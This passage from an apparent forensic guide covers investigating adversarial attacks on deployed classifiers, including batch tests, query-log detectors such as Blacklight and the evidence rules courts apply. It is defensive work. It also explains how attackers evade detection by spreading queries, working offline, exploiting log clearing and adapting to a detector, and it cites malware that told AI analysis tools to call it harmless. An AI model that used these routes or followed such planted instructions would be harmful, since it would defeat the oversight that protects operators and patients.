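The freedom to choose tests can mislead the investigator as well. If 20 independent tests each have a false positive rate of 5%, the chance that at least one flags an ordinary scan is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The investigator should therefore list the tests in advance and report all the results, as with the attack settings.

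Results from real tests are correlated, so measuring the false positive rate of the whole procedure is better than calculating it. The investigator can run all the tests on several thousand ordinary scans, note each scan's most suspicious rank on any test, and set a single threshold that only 5% of the scans pass. The suspicious scan must then pass the same threshold.

The investigator needs a separate trial to measure the detection rate. They can alter a few hundred comparable scans by attacking the preserved model in several ways, mix them with unaltered scans, and have a colleague run the chosen tests without knowing which are which. Some of the altered scans should come from attacks that were not used to build or tune the tests. The resulting rate applies only to this model, this kind of scan, and the attacks in the trial, and the real attacker may have used a different attack. Once the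 investigator describes the tests in court, future attackers can prepare for them, so the rate may not hold in later cases.

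## Tests on groups and sequences of logged inputs

Tests on a single input ignore the rest of the log. If someone altered many records, those records as a group may differ from ordinary ones even when none looks suspicious on its own. If someone searched for an adversarial sample by querying the deployed model, the failed attempts may still be in the log.

### Comparing a batch with trusted inputs

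A two-sample test checks whether two groups of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution, meaning the same overall pattern of values. The investigator compares a batch from the log, such as all the inputs one account submitted in March, with inputs known to be genuine.

Most of these tests for adversarial samples use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. One common kernel is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the inputs. It gives 1 for identical inputs and almost 0 for distant ones. The usual estimate is

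MMD² = average similarity within the trusted group + average similarity within the batch − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose four trusted patients have frailty grades of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four patients in a suspicious batch have grades of 4, 5, 5 and 6. The six pairs within each group have an average similarity of 0.415, and the 16 pairs across the groups average 0.0276. MMD² is therefore 0.415 + 0.415 − 2 × 0.0276 = 0.775.

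A permutation test shows whether 0.775 is unusually large. If the two groups come from the same distribution, the labels "trusted" and "suspicious" are arbitrary, so the investigator pools the eight grades and divides them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. Only the original division and the same division with the labels swapped give a result as high as 0.775, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three patients in each group, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/20, or 0.1, so the test could not reach the usual 5% threshold.

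Larger batches have too many possible divisions to try them all, so the software tries a random selection. It calculates the p-value by counting the random divisions that score at least as high as the real one, adding one, and dividing the result by one more than the number tried. If 12 of 999 random divisions score at least as high, the p-value is 13/1,000.

### How many inputs the tests need

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) applied an MMD test to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. The medical data were five blood serum measurements that classifiers used to recognise breast cancer. The table shows how many adversarial inputs a batch had to contain for all 200 repetitions of the test to flag it.

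| Attack | Digits | Malware | Medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA, which changes only a few values | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | Not tested |
| Attack on a decision tree | More than 500 | 50 | 50 |

The test accepted ordinary batches about 95% of the time, as it should at a 5% threshold. Two of the malware results are less impressive than they look, because FGSM and the attack on the linear classifier produced values between 0 and 1 for features that can only be 0 or 1. A simple format check would have caught those values.

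The attack on the decision tree for digits changed about one pixel per image. The altered images had an MMD of 0.100 from the training data, compared with 0.105 for genuine test images, so this test could not detect the attack.

Comparing inputs only with training data from the class the model assigned them often helped. For FGSM, it reduced the necessary batch size from 50 to 10 inputs on the malware and medical data. An investigator can likewise compare the suspicious microsurgery records only with trusted ones.

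The test did much worse on more complex images. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that it failed on CIFAR-10, and Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and found three causes:

- The kernel compared raw pixels, which are a poor measure of how similar two photographs are. Gao and colleagues also compared activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer.
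- Nobody had tuned the kernel's settings to separate the two groups. The new test tunes them on one part of the data and uses the rest for the test itself.
- The permutation test assumes that inputs are independent, but an attacker may make several adversarial samples from one image. Dependent inputs can raise the false alarm rate above 5%. The new test replaces the shuffling with a method called the wild bootstrap, which allows for dependence between inputs.

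The third problem also affects logs that contain no adversarial inputs. A batch of 50 records made up of ten visits by each of five patients is much less varied than a batch from 50 different patients, and an ordinary permutation test may flag it for that reason alone.

The revised test detected more attacks than the older tests, mostly with batches of 500 images. It also worked with activations from a network other than the one under attack, so an investigator without the deployed model's weights could try it with a surrogate. Gao and colleagues also tried MMD with local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance, two statistics used to test single inputs. Both versions flagged ordinary batches far more than 5% of the time.

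Investigators will often have far fewer than 500 suspicious inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces MMD with two other statistics, because MMD mainly detects a shift in the average. The first compares how widely the activations spread in each group, and the second compares how the activations respond to random noise added to every input. USAD combines the two and uses a permutation test to set the threshold.

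The next table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5% threshold, for batches containing only PGD samples with a budget of 4/255. In the last column, the attacker took USAD into account.

| Batch size | Gao and colleagues' test | USAD | USAD, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.2% | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 48.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 83.2% | 100% | 100% |

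Combining the statistics matters most against an adaptive attacker. The spread statistic alone detected every ordinary PGD batch of ten, but only 18.6% of the batches designed to evade it. USAD's results are much better than those of most single-input detectors against informed attackers, but its task is easier, since a batch of ten gives the test ten chances to pick up the same pattern. USAD needs the classifier's activations, so it suits a vendor better than an outside investigator.

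### Why a flagged batch does not identify the altered input

The batches in that table contained only adversarial samples, which is unlikely in a real log. Zhou and colleagues also tested batches of 50 that mixed adversarial samples with ordinary images. USAD flagged 90% of the batches with 20 adversarial samples but only 35% of those with ten. The spread statistic alone flagged 77.8% of the batches with ten. If the March recommendation is the only altered record in a batch of 50, any of these tests will probably miss it.

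When a test flags a batch, the result applies to the batch as a whole. If 10 of 50 records are adversarial, a record picked at random has a 20% chance of being one of them. Zhou and colleagues show how to calculate each input's contribution to the result, which helps an investigator decide which records to examine first. But the guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover this ranking, and even a batch flagged by mistake will have a top-ranked record.

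Batch tests also react to harmless changes. In the frailty example, the clerk may have started working in a clinic for older patients. In experiments on digits by Grosse and colleagues, FGSM with a budget of 0.275 gave an MMD of 0.603, but blurring the images gave 1.021 and reducing their resolution gave 2.159. For brain scans, a new scanner or a change in compression could have the same effect.

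As with single-input tests, the trusted inputs should come from the same clinic, equipment and period as the batch. Testing several batches that nobody suspects also helps. If the test flags the clerk's records and those of three colleagues from the same clinic, the cause probably affects the whole clinic. If it flags only the clerk's records, a clinic-wide change is less likely, though the clerk may still see different patients. In one experiment with a harmless change, Zhou and colleagues found that their two statistics still clearly separated the changed batches from the adversarial ones, but other harmless changes may look more like an attack.

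Choosing the batches in advance also matters, because testing each day of a year separately at a 5% threshold would produce about 18 false alarms even if no attack occurred.

### Finding a search in the log

Black-box attacks such as HopSkipJump and Square send the classifier many slightly different versions of one input. Ordinary users rarely do this, so a cluster of near-identical queries can reveal an attack even if no single query looks adversarial. Looking for such clusters is called stateful detection because it requires a record of earlier queries.

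According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a typical stateful defense consists of the classifier, a way of encoding queries, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. It encodes each new query, compares it with the stored ones and raises an alarm if any is too similar. Some versions require several near matches before raising an alarm. Defenses differ mainly in how they encode queries.

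Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers. For every new query, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same user and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the system raises an alarm and deletes that user's stored queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that a user who submitted the CIFAR-10 training images in random order would trigger an alarm on 0.1% of them.

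Chen and colleagues tested the system on two attacks that use only the classifier's output labels. The boundary attack, a predecessor of HopSkipJump, needed an average of 14,720 queries per adversarial sample and triggered 288 alarms. NES, which estimates gradients, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms. If the operator closes an account after every alarm, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial sample. Chen and colleagues also built adaptive versions of the attacks, and the most successful one still triggered 97 alarms on average.

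Both attacks triggered about one alarm per 51 queries because the system had to collect 50 new queries after each reset. An investigator with a saved log has no reason to clear it and can compare each query with all the others, including later ones.

### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed a faster method, which they published at a security conference in 2022. Blacklight gives each image a fingerprint in four steps:

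1. It rounds every colour value down to a multiple of 50, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It computes a hash of each run, mixed with a secret random value.
4. It sorts the hashes as numbers and keeps 50 of them, always from the same end of the list.

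Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of an earlier query from any user. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so two nearly identical images usually share most of their hashes.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. For four of the attacks, it raised the first alarm after two to seven queries and flagged at least 95% of all queries. The boundary attack starts from a very different image and reduces the difference slowly, so the first alarm came after 19 to 48 queries, and Blacklight flagged 62% to 95% of the attack's queries. When the system refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

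The 2019 method flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries in the same comparison on CIFAR-10, which Li and colleagues attribute to the method repeatedly clearing the store. When they simulated attacks that needed only ten queries, Blacklight detected between 31% and 100% of them, depending on the attack, so a very short attack could go undetected.

Speed matters much less in an investigation than in a live service. Li and colleagues rejected direct pixel comparisons because comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes, but an investigator can wait that long for one disputed scan. The investigator can therefore measure the actual distances between images instead of relying on fingerprints, and can also allow for small shifts and rotations.

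### Using the order of the scores

Harmless queries can also be very similar, which can cause false alarms. A security camera may send hundreds of pictures of the same empty corridor, and a hospital may send neighbouring slices of one brain scan. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reduces these false alarms by also looking at the order of the model's scores. An attack uses each answer to choose later queries, so the scores tend to follow a trend, whereas scores for pictures of an unchanging scene should vary randomly.

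The method collects similar queries using randomised fingerprints related to Blacklight's. Once it has at least 15, it takes the classifier's score for each query on the class predicted for the first query. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series are related to earlier ones, and flags the series if the p-value is below 0.025. In a calibration experiment with series of 15 queries, the method detected all the attacks at this threshold and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless series.

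In a larger test, Lee and colleagues prepared 100 series of 50 queries for each of four types. The table shows how many each method flagged when the attacks were made from ImageNet photographs.

| Type of series | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
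| Successive camera pictures | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The new method also made no errors in the CIFAR-10 version. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among thousands of harmless ones. The new method needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It again found nearly all the attack queries, with average false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. With default settings, Blacklight's rates were 31% and 42%. The paper defines this rate in two ways, so the counts in the table are easier to interpret.

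The score test could still raise false alarms on medical data. If a patient has a scan every month and a tumour is slowly growing, the scans are similar and the microsurgery score rises steadily, which is the pattern the test flags. The dates and the patient's identity would usually explain such a series. If the log records labels but not scores, the investigator can get the scores by replaying the queries through the preserved model.

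Adaptive attackers have defeated earlier stateful detectors, including Blacklight. In two of Lee and colleagues' experiments, they succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images. Lee and colleagues argue that their own similarity check is so strict that changing the queries enough to escape it also ruins the attack. In their tests, no adaptive attack got past the check within 50,000 queries. This result is encouraging, but the tests used only two attacks and 20 images per dataset, and Blacklight had also passed its inventors' adaptive tests.

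### What can hide a query trail

An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. For example, 500 accounts sending 40 queries each can make the 20,000 queries that HopSkipJump may need for a good result, but no single account has the 50 earlier queries that the 2019 method requires. The investigator should therefore search the whole log for similar inputs before checking which accounts sent them.

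An attacker can also prepare the adversarial sample offline, on a surrogate model or a copy of the weights, so that the log contains only the finished sample. Chen and colleagues point out that their method by definition can't detect such attacks, and neither can any other method that relies on queries to the deployed model.

The third problem is short retention. Blacklight clears its store regularly, for instance once a day. Li and colleagues estimate that an attacker who worked slowly enough to exploit daily clearing would need an average of 1,092 days and about 1,125 queries with the fastest attack. A live system that clears its store daily could miss the connection between those queries, but an investigator with the full log could still find it. If the operator deletes logs after six months, only about 190 of those queries would remain, and none would remain from a quick attack that ended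 seven months ago.

If a log contains only an ordinary hash of each input, an operator can find exact repeats but not near matches. Blacklight's fingerprints would allow both and need only about 2 gigabytes per million queries. However, Blacklight normally changes its secret value each time it clears its stored fingerprints, and fingerprints made with different values can't be compared. An operator who wants to keep fingerprints as evidence should keep the secret value unchanged or store the inputs themselves.

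### Reading a trail, or its absence

For patient records, the investigator can count the other records close to the disputed one and compare that count with the counts for ordinary records. If 37 records are within 0.02 of the disputed one in every value, and only four of 1,000 ordinary records have as many close neighbours, the count is unusual enough to justify reading the 37 records in order.

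Even a few records can reveal an adversarial perturbation. The table shows an invented series of inputs for one patient on the simplified surgery classifier, in which age stays at 0.5, tumour size at 0.2 and the growth index at 0.1.

| Time | Frailty | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 0.70 | −0.030 | Observation |
| 10:03 | 0.60 | 0.050 | Surgery |
| 10:05 | 0.65 | 0.010 | Surgery |
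| 10:06 | 0.67 | −0.006 | Observation |
| 10:08 | 0.66 | 0.002 | Surgery |

Somebody appears to have been looking for the highest frailty value that still leads to surgery. A clerk correcting a typing error would normally make one change and stop at the value in the patient's chart. But a surgeon checking how much the recommendation depends on frailty, or an engineer testing the software, could produce the same five records. If the patient's real frailty is 0.70 and the hospital acted on the last record, the records are strong evidence that someone chose the false value for its effect on the recommendation. If the hospital acted on the first record, whoever entered the others may only have been curious.

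If the log contains no trail, the investigator can rule out some explanations but not others. Suppose the hospital kept every input from January to March in full, and the investigator searches all accounts and finds nothing similar to the disputed record. It is then very unlikely that an attacker sent a long series of queries through the hospital's own interface in those months, especially if the same search method finds test attacks that a colleague has hidden in a copy of the log. But an attacker who used a surrogate or a copy of the weights, or who made a lucky guess, would leave no trail in the log. If the vendor offers the same classifier to 30 hospitals, the attacker could also have sent the queries through any of the others, so the investigator should ask the vendor to run the same search on its other customers' queries.

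## From a flagged input to the cause of the decision

Suppose both checks on the March recommendation give positive results. Attacks changed the surgery classifier's answer for most comparable patients, and a detector flagged the logged input. To conclude that an attack caused the recommendation, the investigator needs an argument like this:

1. The model is vulnerable to adversarial samples.
2. A detector flagged the logged input.
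3. Without the perturbation, the model would have made a different decision.
4. No benign process explains the perturbation.
5. Therefore, an attack caused the decision.

The checks that Edwards and colleagues propose supply only the first two premises. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to consider the null hypothesis of "benign but harmful" behaviour, in which a model that works as built produces a harmful output without any attack. They also warn that even techniques with full access to a model's internals can indicate a cause but do not automatically prove it.

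A likelihood ratio measures how strong an indicator is. It is the probability of the evidence if an attack caused the decision, divided by its probability if something else did. The investigator starts with a prior, the probability of an attack before seeing the evidence, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so a ratio of 19 would make an attack as likely as not.

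### Vulnerability is weak evidence of an attack

Nearly every undefended classifier is vulnerable, so finding that this one is vulnerable hardly changes the odds that an attack caused the decision. Suppose 95% of comparable classifiers are vulnerable. If an attack caused the decision, the classifier must be vulnerable, and if no attack caused it, there is still a 95% chance that the classifier is vulnerable. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which raises a prior of 5% to about 5.2%.

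A finding about the disputed record can be more informative. An attack that stayed within certain limits must have started from a correctly classified record within those limits, so the investigator can search for one. But ordinary errors often have correctly classified neighbours too. If 12 of 40 ordinary errors have such a neighbour within the same limits, finding one for the disputed record raises the probability of an attack from 5% to 15%. If 36 of the 40 do, the probability rises only to 5.5%.

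The second result may be closer to what happens in practice. *RAT* (2025) uses the distance from an input to the nearest changed decision to detect ordinary misclassifications. In its experiments, this distance worked better than the existing scores it was compared with, including on photographs with 15 common kinds of corruption. A short distance is therefore a sign of an error, whether or not anyone attacked the model.

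The search is more useful when an exact calculation or a certificate rules out such a record, and therefore any attack within those limits.

### How much a flag changes the probability

Suppose a hospital group runs a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate over a log of a million inputs, ten of which are adversarial. It flags nine of the ten adversarial inputs, but also about 20,000 of the others. Only about one flag in 2,200 is correct, so a flag from this search is little more than a reason to look at the input more closely.

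The calculation is different when the investigator already has a reason to suspect one input. Suppose the prior probability that the March recommendation involved an adversarial input is 5%. Among 1,000 disputes like it, 50 would involve an adversarial input and 950 would not. The detector would flag 45 of the 50 and 19 of the 950, so 45 of the 64 flagged inputs would be adversarial. A flag therefore raises the probability from 5% to about 70%.

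This result assumes that the 2% false positive rate holds for disputed inputs, and it probably doesn't. Researchers usually measure false positives on ordinary inputs, most of which the model classifies correctly. The March recommendation is disputed because it looks wrong. If it is wrong, the main alternative to an attack is a natural error, an unaltered input that the model misclassifies. The investigator therefore needs to know how often the detector flags natural errors.

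The table repeats the calculation with three false positive rates, keeping the prior at 5% and the detection rate at 90%.

| False positive rate | Adversarial inputs flagged, out of 50 | Other inputs flagged, out of 950 | Probability that a flagged input is adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 20% | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 70% | 45 | 665 | 6% |

### Detectors often flag natural errors

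The 70% in the last row comes from *AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which tested five existing detectors on images that a classifier of small photographs got wrong. These were 500 training images and 500 images altered to imitate weather conditions. Nobody had attacked the classifier, but the detectors flagged about 70% of the images on average.

The new detector in the same paper flagged up to 97% of these natural errors. It measures how strongly the classifier's answer depends on the activations in one layer, and this dependence is much greater for misclassified images, whatever caused the error. On the same classifier, it flagged none of the ordinary images and an average of 99.6% of the adversarial samples from eight attacks. An investigator who used only those two figures would treat a flag as near-certain proof of an attack. But if the detector flags 97% of natural errors,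 a flag on a misclassified image raises the probability that it is adversarial from a prior of 5% to only 5.1%.

Chen and colleagues consider this a strength, because an operator who wants to stop wrong decisions should want to catch both kinds. But an investigator who already knows the decision was wrong learns almost nothing from the flag.

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, also aimed to detect both natural and adversarial errors with one score. Their detector compares the classifier's output on a photograph with its output on the mirror image. On ImageNet, the score separated adversarial images from correctly classified ones with an AUC of 0.966, and natural errors from correctly classified ones with an AUC of 0.823.

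The best response to this problem is to set the threshold using natural errors. In the experiments by Bahat and colleagues, adversarial images mostly scored higher than natural errors, so a high enough threshold could separate many of them. The hospital could collect scans that the classifier got wrong and that nobody had a reason to alter, and choose a threshold that only 2% of them exceed. The detection rate would fall, but even at 45%, a flag would raise the probability from 5% to 54%.

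A good classifier makes few natural errors, so the 2% is uncertain. If 8 of 400 new errors exceed the threshold, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 4%. The probability after a flag would be 70% at the low end of that range and 37% at the high end. Surgeons also have to agree that each of the 400 recommendations was wrong.

If a retrained copy of the detector flags the same input, that second flag is much weaker evidence of an adversarial input than the first. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) trained a detector ten times and counted how often each run mistook a clean input for an adversarial one. More clean inputs were flagged in two, three or four of the ten runs than chance would predict, so some clean inputs look adversarial to this kind of detector even when it is retrained.

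### Where the prior comes from

A 5% prior probability of an attack is high for a wrong decision picked at random from a log. Suppose a classifier handles a million inputs and makes natural errors on 1% of them, or 10,000. If ten attacks also succeed, attacks account for ten of 10,010 wrong decisions, or 0.1%. To raise that probability to 5%, the investigator needs other evidence that is about 53 times as likely under an attack as under a natural error. Such evidence might be that someone with access to the record stood to gain from that recommendation.

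Public records don't show how many attacks to expect per million inputs. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes individual cases but doesn't count the inputs among which they occurred. It separates exercises, in which researchers attack a system to show that they can, from incidents. The exercises include successful evasions of a commercial email filter and a commercial malware detector in 2019. In one incident, fraudsters used fake videos made from other people's photographs to get past the face recognition in a Chinese tax system, and issued false invoices worth about $77 million. Using such videos is a much cruder method than adding a small perturbation.

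In a 2022 position paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial samples a low priority. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found simple changes to the pages' appearance.

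Attackers also try to mislead newer systems. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described malware with a hidden instruction for AI analysis tools to report the file as harmless. The instruction had no effect on the models Check Point tried. It wouldn't count as a small perturbation of an otherwise ordinary input.

Few attacks have been documented, so an investigator has no basis for assuming that they are common. This doesn't prove that they are rare, since few operators look for them and many don't keep the inputs. The small number of cases is also a reason to divide the prior probability of tampering between different kinds. A false tumour size typed into a form should get a larger share than a computed perturbation, unless the suspect had the skill and access to compute one.

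The investigator should write down the prior and the reasons for it before running the detector. Two experts who accept the same detector result can still disagree if one started with a prior of 5% and the other with 0.1%. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the second expert would end with a probability of about 4%. Reporting the likelihood ratio separately lets a judge or a hospital board see how much of the disagreement comes from the prior.

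### Rerunning the decision without the perturbation

Even if somebody altered the input, the alteration may not have caused the decision, because the model might have recommended microsurgery anyway. To find out, the investigator has to do a counterfactual test, running the original input through the preserved model with everything else unchanged and comparing the two decisions.

The original version of a flagged input may survive in a scanner's archive, a laboratory system, a backup, a paper chart or the sender's mailbox. The investigator should confirm the original's source, because the party that supplies it may have an interest in the result. A vendor facing a lawsuit would probably rather blame an attack than a faulty product, and could produce a false "original" that the model classifies correctly. A hash or a backup made before the dispute protects against this.

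Suppose the log records the example patient from earlier sections with an age of 0.5, frailty of 0.4, tumour size of 0.2 and growth index of 0.1. The simplified classifier's score is 0.21, so it recommends surgery. The paper chart gives a frailty of 0.7 and a tumour size of 0.1. With both chart values, the score is −0.08 and the classifier recommends observation, so the differences between the log and the chart changed the decision.

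To find out which difference mattered, the investigator restores the values one at a time. Restoring only the tumour size gives a score of 0.16, which still means surgery. Restoring only the frailty gives −0.03, which means observation. Only the change in frailty was enough by itself to cause the wrong recommendation.

Restoring one value at a time can also lead an investigator to conclude wrongly that none of the changes mattered. Suppose the chart instead gives an age of 0.4 and a frailty of 0.6, and agrees with the log on the other two values. Restoring only the age gives 0.09, and restoring only the frailty gives 0.05, so the recommendation is surgery both times. Restoring both gives −0.07, and the recommendation becomes observation. Each change was enough by itself to produce the surgery recommendation, so undoing only one did not alter it. With only a few altered fields, the investigator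 can test every combination.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a test of this kind in their fictional case of the financial assistant. The firm suspects a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant searches, but the entry alone doesn't reproduce the harmful advice. So the investigation turns to the model, where the provider finds evidence of poisoned training examples.

### When the original is gone

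Without the original input, the investigator can only estimate it. They could smooth the logged scan, clean it with a purifier, or search for the nearest input that the model classifies correctly. For a patient record, they could replace a doubtful value with the average from the patient's other visits.

Searching for the nearest correctly classified input is the least reliable of these methods, because the search stops only when the decision changes, so it gives the same result for many natural errors as for adversarial inputs.

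Smoothing and purification can change a natural error into a correct decision, even though neither is designed to produce a particular answer. Bahat and colleagues found that natural errors tend to be unstable under harmless changes, such as mirroring. Purification can also change the content of the image. A program that learned what brain scans usually look like may remove a small, unusual tumour, and the new decision would then be based on a scan that no longer matches the patient.

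The investigator can measure this problem by applying the same method to cases whose cause is known. Suppose purification restores the correct decision for 90 of 100 adversarial scans that a colleague made for the test, and for 60 of 100 natural errors. A restored decision then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which raises a 5% prior probability of an attack to about 7%. If purification restored only 3 of the 100 natural errors, the ratio would be 30 and the probability would rise to 61%.

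An estimate of this kind also overlaps with the detector's evidence. Feature squeezing, for instance, flags a scan because smoothing changes the model's output. If the investigator then smooths the same scan and reports that the decision changed, this is largely the same observation, and multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count it twice. The recovered original scan avoids this problem because it is new evidence about what happened to the input.

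If the counterfactual test fails, meaning the model gives the same wrong recommendation for the original input as for the altered one, the perturbation didn't cause the harm, though somebody may have attempted an attack. The hospital would then need to fix the model as well as find the person who altered the record.

### Compression, noise and other benign causes

A perturbation can change the decision without anyone having intended it. Suppose the scanner's archive holds a scan that the model classifies correctly, and the log holds a slightly different version that it misclassifies, so the counterfactual test is positive. The hospital's software may have compressed the scan before sending it to the model, and compression alone may have moved a borderline scan across the decision boundary.

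Compression is also a serious problem for detectors. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested whether several deepfake detectors used together could reveal adversarial pictures. The method makes controlled changes to a picture and records how each detector's score shifts, which gives 24 measurements. A classifier trained on these measurements had an AUC of 0.981 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of unattacked fake pictures.

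Resaving pictures as medium-quality JPEGs produced almost the same pattern of measurements as an attack, with a similarity above 0.92, where 1 is an exact match in shape. The similarity for noise and blur stayed below 0.70. Genuine pictures saved at low JPEG quality almost always caused a false alarm, so an investigator would be badly wrong to rely on the 0.5% figure for a log of low-quality JPEGs.

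Some detectors are better at distinguishing certain kinds of damage from an attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.4% in a test with Gaussian noise, which resembles the random noise of a sensor, and argues that its method doesn't mistake natural corruption for an attack. That test doesn't establish how the detector would treat a compressed scan. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) comes much closer to the investigator's question. It points out that almost all earlier detectors only separate attacked images from unattacked ones, and proposes a method that also tries to tell intentional from unintentional noise.

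Each benign cause leaves different evidence, and the investigator can check for most of them without a detector.

| Possible benign cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Compression | Compress other original scans in the same way and count how many decisions change |
| Sensor noise or a damaged sensor | Look for the same pattern in other scans from that machine |
| A file damaged in transmission | Compare the received file's hash with the hash of the sender's copy |
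| A fault in the preprocessing | Run the old and new code on the same raw inputs, and look for the same error in other patients' records |
| A typing error or a wrong unit | Compare the record with the chart or the measuring device |

Preprocessing faults deserve particular attention in the surgery case because a single fault can explain the whole run of bad recommendations. If a code change swaps two columns, the same error appears in every record the code processes. Edwards and colleagues also suggest using tools that explain the model's decisions and asking experts whether the explanations make sense. If they don't, the investigator should go back to how the system collects data and prepares the inputs.

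It is enough for the investigator to show that the specific benign processes in this system rarely produce such a perturbation, and that an attack would. The investigator doesn't have to rule out every benign process, which nobody could do because there may be some that nobody has thought of.

The evidence is strongest when the investigator has the original image, the logged image and the model's weights. The investigator subtracts the original from the logged image and checks whether each pixel changed in the direction that increases the model's error. In an image of 784 pixels, independent random noise would match that direction on about 50% of the pixels, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. A match on 70% would be 11 standard deviations higher, so random noise would be an extremely poor explanation.

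Compression and blur change neighbouring pixels together, so unusual levels of agreement are more common than this calculation suggests. Accidental noise that caused an error should also show a little more than 50% agreement, because noise that changes a decision tends to be noise that happened to point in the harmful direction. A fairer comparison is to run a few thousand other scans through the hospital's actual compression and preprocessing, then measure agreement in those whose decisions changed. If none shows agreement above 58%, then 70% is very hard to explain as an accident.

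A patient record with four values offers nothing comparable, because a change to one value has an even chance of moving it in the harmful direction by accident.

The fourth premise also leaves out malicious causes other than adversarial samples. An input with a backdoor trigger can satisfy all four premises, so the investigator must also examine the model's training history or compare the model with a trusted version.

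### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

If the case goes to a US federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may hear the investigator's opinion. Courts used to apply the Frye test, which admitted expert scientific evidence only if the scientific community generally accepted it (Baggili and Behzadan). Since the Supreme Court's Daubert decision in 1993, judges have weighed general acceptance alongside other factors, such as testing, known error rates and peer-reviewed publication.

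Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets the main requirements for expert testimony. The testimony has to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, many courts had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment therefore wrote into the rule that the party offering the testimony has to show the judge that it more likely than not meets the requirements.

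That standard applies to the method and doesn't require the method's result to be more likely than not. A judge could find a detector reliable and admit the evidence, even though the probability of an attack after a flag is only 19%. The jury would then have to weigh the flag together with the other evidence. In an ordinary civil trial, the claimant usually has to show that an attack was more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so even the 70% in the earlier calculation would be far too low by itself.

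Attacking a model with known algorithms should meet the Daubert factors fairly well. Other examiners can repeat the test, the algorithms are published, and researchers in the field routinely use them to measure how vulnerable models are. A successful attack is also easy to demonstrate in court. Relevance is harder to establish, because a model's vulnerability is weak evidence about a particular decision.

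Detectors face more serious objections. The opposing expert could cite Carlini and Wagner, who concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial samples are not. There is plenty of peer-reviewed work on detectors, but much of it explains how they fail. No detector is generally accepted as a way to explain an old decision. The expert must also apply the method reliably to the facts of the case, which makes the choice of comparison inputs crucial. An expert with a reliable method could still fail this requirement by measuring false positives on ordinary scans when the dispute is about a misclassified one.

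### The status of proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI. Which rule applies is less clear when no expert testifies. For example, a technician might run a commercial detector, print "adversarial: 98%" and bring the page to court without knowing how the program works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who argues that US evidence rules are mostly adequate for AI but have a gap here.

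Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap by applying the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated output. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the early history. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

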